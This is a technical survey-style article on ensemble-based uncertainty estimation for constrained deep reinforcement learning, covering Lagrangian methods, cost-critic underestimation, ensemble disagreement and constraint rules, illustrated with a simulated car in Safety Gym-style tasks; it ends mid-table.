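# Ensemble-based uncertainty estimation for constrained deep reinforcement learning

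## Constrained reinforcement learning and where its estimates come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a cost, which measures harm such as collisions, and requires the agent to keep the expected total cost under a limit. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks make the decisions and predictions. The agent does not know in advance what its actions will cost, so it has to estimate this from experience, which is limited early in training. Many methods therefore train several networks to make the same prediction and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of what the agent has not yet learned.

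As an example, a small car has to drive to a goal across a floor with obstacles on it, and whenever it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. At each time step the agent receives the state (the car's speed, the direction of the goal, the distance to nearby obstacles) and chooses an action, which is how hard to drive each of the two wheels. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns states into actions. The agent receives reward for progress towards the goal. Each step in which the car touches an obstacle has a cost of 1, and other steps have a cost of 0. This is close to a task in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot environments that Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In their experiments an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the limit on expected cost is 25, so the car may touch obstacles in up to 2.5% of steps on average.

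### A limit on an average

The usual formal statement of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of the possible states and actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a limit d, the budget. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Write J_r(π) for the expected sum of rewards over an episode under policy π, and J_c(π) for the expected sum of costs. The agent's problem is then to

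maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

Some methods discount future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. This changes the units of the budget. A car that touches something in 2.5% of its steps has a cost of 25 over 1,000 steps, but a discounted cost of about 2.5 when γ is 0.99.

J_c(π) is an expectation, so the constraint does not limit the cost of any single episode. A car that drives nine episodes out of ten without contact and scrapes along a pillar for 250 steps in the tenth has an average cost of 25, which meets the budget. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) object in *Sauté RL* that a self-driving vehicle that stays in its lane "on average" can still end in catastrophe. Their method adds the unspent part of the budget to the state, so that the limit applies to each episode. Other stricter constraints cap the probability of a high-cost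 episode, or the mean cost of the worst few per cent. Much of the work with ensembles still constrains only the average. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove their safety guarantee for expected cost, which would not rule out the car's behaviour in this example.

### The penalty that adjusts itself

Ray and colleagues give two reasons not to replace the constraint with a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward for each collision. First, nobody can work out in advance which penalty corresponds to a budget of 25. A penalty that is too small produces a reckless car, and one that is too large may prevent the car from learning anything. Second, a fixed trade-off ignores safety during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

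A Lagrange multiplier, λ, replaces the fixed penalty with one that moves during training. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d).

It alternates between two steps. First it improves the policy with λ held still. Then it updates λ by the rule that *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as standard, with a step size η:

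λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c(π) − d)).

If λ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and the car averages a cost of 45 against its budget of 25, the new multiplier is 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.7. Suppose a shortcut between two pillars adds 3 to the expected reward and 5 to the expected cost. At λ = 0.5 the shortcut was worth 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so the policy update favoured it. At λ = 0.7 it is worth 3 − 3.5 = −0.5, so the next update steers away from it. If the average cost then drops to 15, λ falls to 0.6 and the shortcut breaks even. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation, and in this example it rises when the car is over budget and falls when the car is under.

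The multiplier λ overshoots because it keeps rising for as long as the cost is above the budget. By the time the car has become careful enough, λ may be far too high. The car then drives too cautiously, λ falls, and the collisions return. Much research has tried to damp this cycle. In 2020, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed adding terms that respond to the current size of the excess and to its trend, as an industrial controller does. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them. These methods make λ respond better to the cost figure, but they don't address whether that figure is accurate.

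### Cost critics and dynamics models

The simplest way to estimate J_c(π) is to drive the car and average the cost over episodes. Ray and colleagues did this in their Car experiments, using 30,000 steps per batch and 10 million steps in total. But the agent cannot determine from this average which of its actions led to the collisions, so it also needs a learned prediction. A network can learn to predict two main things.

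A cost critic is a network that takes a state and an action and predicts the cumulative cost from then on under the current policy. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) write it as Q_c(s, a) in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The critic is trained so that its prediction for the present state matches the cost of this step plus the discounted cost it predicts from the next state. If the car touches a pillar now (cost 1) and the critic predicts 8 from the next state, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the training target is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92. A second critic, Q_r, does the same for reward. The algorithm improves the policy by shifting it towards actions with a higher value of Q_r(s, a) − λ Q_c(s, a).

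A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. The algorithm can use it to simulate entire episodes, add up the predicted rewards and costs, and adjust the policy before the real car moves. Vignola and colleagues write J_c(π, f) for the expected cost of policy π when the world follows model f, and f* for the true dynamics. Because f* is unknown, the algorithm can compute only J_c(π, f), even though the budget applies to J_c(π, f*).

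A cost critic is valid for only one policy, so it goes out of date whenever the policy changes. A dynamics model does not depend on the policy, but each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so small errors can grow over a long episode. Both let an agent learn from fewer collisions. Ray and colleagues point out that an agent with neither a model nor a store of past experience has to keep having accidents to learn about them. Off-policy methods avoid some of that repetition by training their critics on data that earlier policies collected.

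### Why optimisation finds the underestimates

Suppose that the car can take either of two routes, that each has a true expected cost of 20, and that the critic's estimate for each is 4 too high or 4 too low with equal probability. On average the critic is right about both. But the policy update favours the route that looks cheaper. In three cases out of four at least one estimate is 16, and only in the fourth are both 24, so the estimate for the chosen route averages 18. With ten such routes it averages about 16. Nothing is wrong with the critic on average; the bias comes from the choice. In symbols, with ε for an error whose mean is zero,

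E[min over a of (Q_c(s, a) + ε)] ≤ min over a of Q_c(s, a).

Wu and colleagues derive the underestimation of cost from this inequality and identify two things that make it worse. First, the low estimate becomes part of the training target for other states, so the error spreads. Second, off-policy data come from older policies, so the critic's estimates for the current policy have larger errors. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how underestimation makes a dangerous region look safe, so the agent goes there if the region contains reward.

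The same selection occurs with errors in a dynamics model. If the model overestimates the car's grip on the floor, it predicts no cost for fast, tight turns around pillars, and a policy trained in the model will learn to rely on them.

Errors in cost estimates also do more damage than errors in reward estimates. If every reward estimate were 10 too high, the ranking of actions would stay the same and so would the policy. The multiplier's update, however, depends on the difference between the estimated cost and a fixed budget. Suppose the car's true cost is 30, its estimated cost is 20 and the budget is 25. With λ at 0.7 and η at 0.01, the multiplier should rise to 0.75 but instead falls to 0.65, which reduces the penalty for collisions while the car is over budget. Wu and colleagues point out that even a small error reverses the direction of the update if it puts the estimate on the wrong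 side of the threshold.

Measurements support the argument. Wu and colleagues trained SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier, and compared its critic's predictions with the discounted cost of the same policy averaged over 100 test episodes. On the two tasks they show, the critic severely underestimated the cost and the policy satisfied the constraint poorly. Gao and colleagues ran a similar check, using 1,000 episodes for each true value, on a multiplier method of the Stooke type and on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which solves a small constrained problem at every update instead of keeping a running multiplier. Both methods underestimated cost across several environments. CPO does so even though it learns from the current policy's own data, so fresh data do not remove the bias. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*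 (2026) still gives underestimation as the reason off-policy multiplier methods violate their constraints. Underestimation is unlikely to be the only reason. A slow multiplier also produces violations, and Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximations in its update.

### Several networks instead of one

An ensemble is a set of networks, called members, that all learn to make the same prediction. Wu and colleagues train several cost critics that share an architecture and data but start from different random weights. The members tend to give similar estimates where the car has driven often. Where it has rarely driven, they extrapolate differently and disagree more. Vignola and colleagues apply the idea to models of the dynamics. In their illustration, a car must reach a goal without hitting tyres, and the algorithm runs the same policy in several plausible models. If the car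 hits a tyre in any of them, the policy has to change. An algorithm can raise its cost estimate where the members disagree, or require every member's prediction to stay within the budget. Both rules counteract the selection of underestimates, but how well they work depends on whether the members disagree strongly where their predictions are wrong.

### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

An underestimate tends to correct itself in time, because the car takes the route that looked safe, hits the pillar, and the critic learns from the collision. Collisions in a simulator are harmless, and many algorithms aim only for a policy that satisfies the constraint once training is over. Safe exploration is the harder requirement that the agent also satisfy the constraint while it learns. OpenAI's release note for *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents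 without having to experience them.

Researchers measure this in different ways. Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its total number of steps. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run passes if its cost rate is at most 0.025. If the car averages a cost of 200 for its first 100 episodes and 10 for the next 900, its cost rate is 0.029, and it fails. If it then drives another 1,000 episodes at 10, the rate drops to 0.0195, and it passes. Ray and colleagues concede that a long run can hide early collisions in the average. Vignola and colleagues set a stricter standard, J_c(π_n, f*) ≤ d for the policy π_n of every training episode n. The car fails this standard however long it trains, because some of its early policies exceeded the budget.

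Vignola and colleagues accept that no policy can count as safe under the strict standard without some assumption about the dynamics, because there are no data before the first episode. They assume a rough prior model with a known bound on its error, and at least one policy that stays under budget by a margin in every model within that bound. A simulator or old recordings might supply these, but an agent that starts without them can at best become safe in later episodes.

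### The benchmarks

Three collections of simulated tasks recur in this literature. Safety Gym has 18 constrained environments, combining three robots with three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box) at two densities of obstacles. It rearranges the layout at the start of every episode so that the agent cannot memorise a route. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it on maintained software and added robots, tasks and more realistic scenes in which the agent sees only through a camera. The Real-World RL suite, from *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), deals mostly with a machine's own joints, its balance and the force on its feet. Its observations range from 5 numbers for the cart-pole, a cart that must swing up a pole and balance it, to 78 for the quadruped. A safety coefficient between 0 and 1 sets how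 tight the limits are, with 0 the hardest.

| Suite | Agents | What is costly |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Point, Car, Doggo (four-legged) | Entering a hazard zone; touching a vase, a pillar or a moving "gremlin"; pressing the wrong button |
| Safety-Gymnasium | The same three, a racecar, an ant, and multi-agent robots | Hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins as before; crossing a boundary wall; speed, in the velocity tasks |
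| Real-World RL suite | Cart-pole, walker, quadruped, humanoid | Leaving the permitted track or accelerating too hard (cart-pole); joint angles or speeds out of range; falling or tipping over; too much force on the feet |

The designer decides which events incur a cost, and the choices can be surprising. In the easier constrained version of Safety Gym's Goal task, the robot can hit a vase on the floor without incurring any cost.

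Ray and colleagues also published baseline results relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. On the six Car environments, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier reduced the cost above the budget to 0.4% of PPO's and kept 37% of its reward. CPO kept 79% of the reward, with 36% of the excess cost. On the six environments with the four-legged Doggo, PPO with a multiplier stayed close to the budget but earned essentially no reward, although plain PPO had learned to walk. Ray and colleagues tuned these algorithms by hand and ran only three random seeds per environment, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

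## What disagreement among ensemble members measures

Ensemble members disagree more where data are sparse because their random starting weights still affect their predictions there. The size of the disagreement also depends on how the designer sets up the members, and it does not reflect every error.

### Why the members differ

The members of a deep ensemble, the most common design, differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Before training, each network computes a different arbitrary function. Training fits these functions to the same data points but does little to make them agree elsewhere.

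For idealised networks of infinite width, which Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) analyse in *Why So Pessimistic?*, this has an exact form. Let g_i(x) be the output of member i at input x before training, and let y_j be the observed value at training input x_j. After training, the member predicts

f_i(x) = Σ_j w_j(x) y_j + [ g_i(x) − Σ_j w_j(x) g_i(x_j) ].

The weights w_j(x) depend on how similar x is to the training inputs. They are the same for every member, and so is the first sum, which comes from the data. The bracket is what remains of the random starting function. At a training input, the weight on that input is 1 and the other weights are 0, so the bracket is 0. Far from all training inputs, every weight is close to 0, so the bracket is almost equal to g_i(x).

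Suppose there is one training example, with a cost of 8, and two members whose initial outputs there are 3 and 5. After training, both predict 8. At a nearby input with a weight of 0.95, where the initial outputs were 3.4 and 4.9, they predict 8.15 and 7.75. At a distant input with a weight of 0.1, where the initial outputs were 9 and 2, they predict 9.5 and 2.3. The gap of 7.2 is a sign that data are missing, but its size comes from the networks' initialization and does not depend on the true cost. If both networks had started at 9 there, the gap would have been almost zero.

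Designers therefore often add other sources of difference. One is the bootstrap, which gives each member its own dataset, drawn with replacement from the original. When the original is large, each member's dataset omits about 37% of the examples and repeats some of the others. If the car has scraped a certain pillar only once, roughly a third of the members are trained without that collision, and their estimates near the pillar will differ from the rest.

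Another way to make members differ is the randomised prior function, which Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018. Each member's prediction is the sum of two networks, f_i(x) + p_i(x). Training changes only f_i, while p_i keeps its random initial weights. If p_i outputs 6 where the observed cost is 8, f_i learns to output 2. Where there are no data, training does not teach f_i to cancel p_i, so the random part remains in the prediction. Choosing the scale of p_i gives the designer some control over how much the members differ there. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) also lists different loss functions and different functional forms as options.

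Random seeds seem to contribute more to ensemble disagreement than resampling the training data does. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the two effects on four image and text classification tasks by training a whole ensemble on each of several resampled datasets. The uncertainty due to resampling was 0.21 to 0.55 times the uncertainty due to seeds. An ordinary deep ensemble, which varies only the seed, gave uncertainty estimates 83% to 94% as large as the seed component and ranked the test examples in nearly the same order. None of these tasks involved reinforcement learning, where the data also depend on the agent's actions.

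*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) derives that averaging m members with independent seeds divides the seed part of the variance by m and leaves the data part unchanged. Jain and Bates conclude that practitioners who want less uncertain predictions may gain more from a larger ensemble than from more data. This advice has limits for the car, because a larger ensemble makes the average steadier but adds no information about what lies behind a pillar that the car has never passed.

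### Splitting the total variance

Cost also depends on chance. The same fast turn may end in a long scrape on one attempt and in no contact on the next, and no amount of data will change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, while epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of data. To tell them apart, each member k has to output a variance σ_k² as well as a mean μ_k. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, train their members with a Gaussian likelihood, which for an observed value y amounts to minimising

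(y − μ_k)² / (2σ_k²) + ½ log σ_k².

A large σ_k² reduces the first term where outcomes scatter, and the second term stops the network from reporting a large variance everywhere.

With K members, the average prediction and the variance of the members' means are

μ̄ = (1/K) Σ_k μ_k and V_means = (1/K) Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)².

The disagreement is the square root of V_means. To derive the total variance, imagine picking a member at random and then drawing a cost from its predicted distribution. The expected square of a draw from member k is σ_k² + μ_k², so the variance of the whole procedure is

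(1/K) Σ_k (σ_k² + μ_k²) − μ̄² = (1/K) Σ_k σ_k² + (1/K) Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)².

The first term on the right is the average of the members' own variances, the aleatoric part. The second is the variance of their means, the epistemic part. Suppose five members predict the cost of an episode in which the car takes the fast turn:

| Member | Mean | Own variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 34 |
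| 3 | 22 | 36 |
| 4 | 24 | 40 |
| 5 | 26 | 35 |

The average of the means is 22. The aleatoric variance is 175 / 5 = 35, the epistemic variance is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 5 = 8, and the total variance is 43. The disagreement, which is the standard deviation of the means, is √8, or about 2.8, and the total standard deviation is about 6.6. If the car takes this turn many more times, the epistemic variance should shrink while the aleatoric variance stays the same.

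The budget in a CMDP applies to expected cost, so the relevant uncertainty is about the mean. An agent that adds a margin for the full 6.6 will avoid turns that it has measured well, just because their outcomes vary. In practice, measures often combine uncertainty about the mean with variation in outcomes. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare three measures that earlier work had used with dynamics models: the largest of the members' own standard deviations, the total standard deviation, and the largest distance between two members' mean predictions. Only the last measures disagreement alone. They add that all error in a deterministic simulator is epistemic, so a member's own variance in that setting also reflects how badly the model fits.

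Five members give only a rough estimate of the variance. Dividing by K − 1 instead of K, the usual correction for small samples, raises the estimate from 8 to 10. Even if the five means were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of that estimate would be about 70% of the true variance.

Many critics output only a mean, so disagreement among members is the only measure available. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar split for critics that predict a whole distribution of outcomes, as some cost critics do. The epistemic part is the variance across members at each quantile, averaged over the quantiles, and the aleatoric part is the variance of the averaged distribution.

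### Members as draws from a posterior

The spread has a Bayesian interpretation. Bayes' rule gives each setting w of a network's weights a probability in the light of the data D,

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w),

where p(w) is the prior, the probability before any data. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to climate prediction, describes each weight setting as a subjective opinion about the randomness in the data. The posterior ranks these opinions by how well they explain the data and how plausible they were beforehand. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network. If the members are approximately draws from it, however, their average approximates the posterior mean and the variance of their means approximates the posterior variance. In the example above, four of the five members predict a mean cost below the budget of 25, so the probability that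 the fast turn is within budget would be about 80%.

Disagreement among ensemble members is a meaningful measure of uncertainty only if the members are draws from the Bayesian posterior, which Filos and colleagues note is true only under certain assumptions. Jain and Bates prove that an uncertainty estimate from networks fitted to resampled data approaches the Bayesian estimate as the amount of data grows. Their measure is the mutual information between prediction and weights, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. If two members each give a collision a probability of 0.5, the measure is zero because they agree. If one gives 0.1 and the other 0.9, it is 0.53 bits, although the average is again 0.5.

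The proof requires that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities, that the prior does not rule this setting out, and that different settings give different predictions. These conditions hold in a two-parameter logistic regression, where 100 fits to resampled data looked very similar to 100 draws from the true posterior. Deep networks violate at least the last condition, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the predictions. Jain and Bates concede this, and they also concede that the link between resampled fits and the posterior weakens when data are scarce. Safe agents depend most on their uncertainty estimates when they have little data.

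*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) trained ten networks on 200 noisy samples from a known function. The total uncertainty covered the noisy data almost perfectly, but the epistemic band covered the whole underlying function only in an extended version of the method, where it was somewhat too wide. The epistemic uncertainty fell as the training data increased, and adding members made it more stable.

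### Errors that all members share

If y is the true expected cost, the members' average squared error splits in the same way as the variance did:

(1/K) Σ_k (μ_k − y)² = (μ̄ − y)² + (1/K) Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)².

Suppose the true cost of the fast turn is 30. The members' average squared error is then 72, of which 64 comes from the error of their average estimate and 8 from their disagreement. The agent can compute the disagreement term but not the error term, which depends on the unknown true cost. A designer who relies on the members' standard deviation of 2.8 would think the estimate of 22 is probably within a few units of the true cost, when it is 8 too low.

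This can easily happen to the car if the floor is sometimes wet and the state doesn't include moisture. Every member then learns the average grip over wet and dry days and underestimates the cost on a wet day. Resampling and new seeds don't help, because the information is missing from every dataset. The networks may also be unable to represent the true function. Benechehab and colleagues call this approximation error and count it as epistemic, along with the estimation error that comes from too little data. Members with the same architecture are likely to make similar approximation errors, so their disagreement can stay small.

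Carrasco-Davis and colleagues try to capture some of the error that disagreement misses by adding the distance between the average prediction and the training target to the disagreement. They use the sum to choose which past experiences a game-playing agent should train on again, and this outperformed their baselines on the Atari benchmark. But a critic's target includes the critic's own estimate for the next state, so if all members are wrong about the next state, the target will be wrong too.

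Uncertainty estimation does not require an ensemble. Benechehab and colleagues found that a single dynamics model outperformed ensembles on a benchmark of recorded robot data. The model predicts the parts of the next state one at a time, conditioning each on the earlier ones. They attribute the result to better calibration, meaning that the model's predicted variance matched its errors more closely.

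### From the next state to the cumulative cost

In an ensemble of dynamics models, the members disagree about the next state, so for the car their spread is a distance or a speed. A disagreement of 10 centimetres about the car's position is harmless in the middle of an empty floor, but five centimetres from a pillar it can mean that some models predict a collision and others don't. The spread in predicted states is therefore a poor guide to uncertainty about cost. To estimate that uncertainty, the algorithm has to run the policy through each model and compare the resulting costs, J_c(π, f_k). This comparison also detects cases where the models differ by only a millimetre per step but place the car on different sides of a pillar after 200 steps.

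Critics predict cumulative cost, so their disagreement is in the same units as the budget. Filos and colleagues make a similar point about reward. Disagreement among dynamics models reflects every unpredictable detail of the environment, including those irrelevant to the task, whereas disagreement about values reflects only what affects the return. Their method uses a single model instead of an ensemble. It estimates one state's value several times, each time running the model forward for a different number of steps and then adding the learned value of the state it reaches. In a one-dimensional illustration, the spread of these estimates was zero at the trained states and clearly above zero elsewhere.

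*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) calls uncertainty measures "myopic" if they cover only the present step, such as state visit counts. A familiar state can still have uncertain consequences. For example, the car may have left its garage a thousand times and have almost no data about the far end of the hall, so its next step is predictable but the cumulative cost from the garage is uncertain. For the estimate at the garage to reflect this, the critic's training targets must propagate uncertainty from later states back to earlier ones.

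### How uncertainty travels through the targets

For problems small enough to store in a table, Zhu, Dong and Lam (2019), in *Efficient Inference and Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, derived a formula for this process. With n observations, the covariance of the estimated action values is approximately Σ/n, where

Σ = (I − γP)⁻¹ W⁻¹ (D_R + D_Q) ((I − γP)⁻¹)ᵀ.

D_R contains the variance of each one-step reward, and D_Q contains the variance that comes from not knowing the transition probabilities. W contains the share of visits that each state and action receives. The formula divides by this share, so a rarely visited state has large uncertainty. P gives the probabilities of moving from one state and action to the next under the optimal policy. The factor (I − γP)⁻¹ equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, which carries each local error back to every earlier state that leads to it. Zhu and colleagues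 also treat constrained problems, but they analyze only the error in the estimated reward, not whether the resulting policy meets the constraint.

A neural ensemble can imitate this backward movement if every member has its own target. Suppose a car drives from A to B to C. It has plenty of data from A and B but has rarely driven beyond C. It incurs no cost between A and C, and the discount factor is 0.9. Five critics estimate the future cost from C as 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. If each critic uses its own estimate of the next place in its target, 81% of this spread remains at A. If all critics use the average estimate instead, their targets at B are identical, so the spread disappears there.

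| Place | Estimates with own targets | Disagreement | Estimates with one shared target | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2.83 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 2.83 |
| B | 1.8, 3.6, 5.4, 7.2, 9.0 | 2.55 | 5.4 for every member | 0 |
| A | 1.62, 3.24, 4.86, 6.48, 8.10 | 2.29 | 4.86 for every member | 0 |

Many algorithms nevertheless use a cautious target shared by all members. For a cost, the shared target could use the average plus one standard deviation, 6 + 2.83 = 8.83, as the estimate at C. The estimate at A is then 0.81 × 8.83 = 7.15. With separate targets, the average plus one standard deviation at A is also 4.86 + 2.29 = 7.15. In a simple chain like this, sharing a target therefore gives the same cautious estimate, but the members no longer disagree.

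Ghasemipour and colleagues proved that with neural networks the caution can turn into its opposite. They worked with rewards, where the cautious estimate is a low one, but for costs the argument is the same with the signs reversed. Let u_j be the random differences between members at state j, and b_j the coefficient with which they enter the estimate at an earlier state. The safety margins are

- with separate targets, the standard deviation of Σ_j b_j u_j;
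- with a shared target, Σ_j b_j × (standard deviation of u_j).

A standard deviation is never negative, so separate targets always give a margin of zero or more. A shared target guarantees this only if no coefficient is negative. In a network, some coefficients can be negative, because raising the training value at one input can lower the prediction at another. For example, if the coefficients are 0.3 and −0.5 and the differences are independent with a standard deviation of 4 each, separate targets give a margin of √(1.2² + 2²) = 2.3. A shared target gives 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, so the safety margin lowers the cost estimate.

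To check that this was not only a theoretical possibility, they simulated random problems with linear models, each with five episodes of five steps. Of 1,000 runs, from which they removed those whose estimates would have diverged, 221 contained at least one estimate with a margin of the wrong sign. They then compared the designs on the antmaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must cross a maze after learning only from recordings of other runs. With separate targets and 64 members, the robot scored 72.6 and 71.4 on the two versions of the largest maze, against 39.6 and 47.5 for the best earlier method they compared. Both designs with shared targets failed completely with both 4 and 64 members, although the programs differed by only two lines. On easier walking and running tasks, the design that shares the lowest of four estimates did as well as separate targets.

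These 2022 experiments used fixed datasets and no budget, so they did not measure how many constraint violations a shared target would cause. When the data came only from an expert, the ensemble with separate targets had no examples of bad actions to generalise from, and the method needed an extra penalty to keep the policy close to the data. An ensemble of 64 separate networks also trained at about a ninth of the speed of one network. Designs that need less computation, such as one network with several output layers, failed on the mazes under most settings.

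### Whether the spread shrinks with data

If disagreement measures lack of data, it should fall as data accumulate. A standard test is DeepSea, a grid in which a diver starts at the top left and moves down one row per step, either to the left or to the right. *Bayesian learning of the optimal action-value function in a Markov decision process* (2025) describes a version that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a treasure in the bottom right corner. Each step to the right gives a reward of −1/(100d) and each step to the left gives +1/(100d), where d is the depth of the grid. The diver reaches the treasure only by moving right at every step, but the small rewards favor moving left. The diver can reach d(d+1)/2 cells, or 210 when d = 20.

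Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, ran the 210-state version with ten small networks, each with a randomised prior function and its own target network. They plotted the estimated value of each action in the starting cell, with a band of two standard deviations. The band was wide at first and narrowed around the true value as episodes accumulated. Once the agent was fairly confident about the best action, it made little effort to reduce its uncertainty about the other. The starting cell is a demanding test because the diver visits it in every episode, but its value depends on a treasure 19 steps away. Lu and colleagues estimate that an agent that does not plan its exploration over many steps needs more than 2²⁰ episodes, about a million, to learn the best policy.

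Other DeepSea experiments from that period are less clear on this point. In *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023), ensemble disagreement fell as the agent visited a state more often, so it behaved like an estimate of the local error, the gap between a prediction and its one-step target. The paper uses a separate measure for the error relative to the true value, because that error should not vanish early in the starting cell, however often the diver passes through it. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (2023) also found that uncertainty fell with more visits, on a 30-by-30 grid, but it used a different approximation to the posterior and no ensemble.

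In 2022, Charpentier and colleagues objected that there was no explicit theoretical or empirical evidence that the uncertainty estimates of such ensembles concentrate as data accumulate. The plot by Lu and colleagues is some evidence, but it covers only one state in one deterministic environment. Charpentier and colleagues compared four methods on three control tasks: balancing a pole, swinging up a two-part arm and landing a spacecraft. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose or failed to settle during training. Epistemic uncertainty fell only for an evidential network, a single network that also estimates how dense the training data are around each input. The ensemble was also poor at distinguishing normal states from states replaced with random noise.

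The two groups used different ensembles. Charpentier and colleagues describe independent networks without the randomised priors that Lu and colleagues added, and used an agent that explored by taking occasional random actions. The scale of the values may also have mattered. As an agent gets better at balancing a pole, it collects more reward per episode, so the values grow, and the differences between members can grow too. With a cost critic, the effect would be the opposite. Predicted costs fall as the policy becomes safer, and the disagreement may shrink even where the agent has learned little new.

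The spread among ensemble members can be too large or too small, even when it shrinks. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) compared the ensemble's variance with one computed through its own Bellman equation, in a grid of seven connected rooms. The ensemble's variance was larger overall, and the agent needed more episodes to reduce it. On the antmaze tasks, by contrast, Ghasemipour and colleagues got their best results by subtracting four or eight standard deviations from the ensemble's average. If the posterior were normal and well calibrated, subtracting two would leave only about a 2% chance that the true value lies below the bound, so the raw spread was probably too small there.

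Existing guarantees do not establish what disagreement measures for deep critics. Zhu and colleagues prove that the variance falls in proportion to 1/n, but only for tabular problems solved exactly. Jain and Bates prove their result for networks that learn fixed labels, whereas a critic's targets change throughout training. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* describes deep ensembles as still the practical standard for value uncertainty, but reports that a single network can match large ensembles with much less computation.

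## Limiting the average and limiting every member

An ensemble produces several predictions for the cost of one policy, and the algorithm has to decide from them whether the policy is within budget. Write f_1 to f_M for the members of an ensemble of dynamics models, and C_m for J_c(π, f_m), the expected cost of policy π when the world follows member m. The average model, f̄, predicts the mean of the members' next states at every step. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

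| Quantity | Formula | Rule that keeps it at or below d |
|---|---|---|
| Cost under the average model | J_c(π, f̄) | Mean constraint |
| Average of the members' costs | C̄ = (1/M) Σ_m C_m | Mean constraint |
| Average plus k standard deviations | C̄ + kS | Confidence-bound constraint |
| Largest member's cost | max_m C_m | Every-member constraint |

The disagreement S is the standard deviation of C_1 to C_M. An ensemble of cost critics has no average model, so a mean constraint can only limit C̄.

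### Averaging models and averaging costs

Suppose the car drives down a corridor for 100 steps with its wheels held straight, 50 centimetres from the wall on each side. One member predicts a drift of 2 centimetres to the left per step, so the car reaches the left wall after 25 steps and scrapes along it for the other 75. A second member predicts the same drift to the right. Each predicts a cost of 75, so the average of their costs is also 75. In the average model, the drifts cancel and the car drives straight at a cost of 0. With a budget of 25, this policy satisfies a limit on J_c(π, f̄), although both members predict three times the budget.

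The gap arises because the cost is zero in the middle of the corridor and high at both edges. It reverses if a pillar stands in the middle of a wide hall and one member predicts that the car passes it on the left while the other predicts that it passes on the right. Both members then predict zero cost, but the average model predicts that the car hits the pillar. The cost under the average model can therefore be higher or lower than the average of the members' costs.

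Published work uses both kinds of average. Vignola and colleagues compare their algorithm with a mean constraint, using the mean dynamics of a Gaussian process (a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for every prediction) in one comparison and the average of the cost critics' outputs in another. *Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) defines a policy's return as the mean of its returns across the possible models, which corresponds to C̄. The distinction is less clear in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022), which introduced an algorithm called LAMBDA. Its equation averages the probabilities of whole trajectories over the sampled models, so an expected cost computed from it equals the average of the models' costs. For the experiment, however, the paper describes taking the average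 trajectory over five models, which would run down the middle of the corridor.

Some simulations switch between members at random. MBPO, the algorithm Vignola and colleagues used as the basis for their neural-network version, picks a new member at each step. In the corridor, the simulated car would then drift left or right at random. After 100 steps the standard deviation of its position would be 20 centimetres, so it would rarely reach a wall. To obtain C_m, the simulation must use member m throughout. Vignola and colleagues therefore keep every member's predictions separate and give the cost critic the member's number as an extra input.

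### Two policies and a budget of 25

Suppose that five members predict these costs for two policies:

| Policy | Members' costs | Average | Disagreement | Average + 1 standard deviation | Largest |
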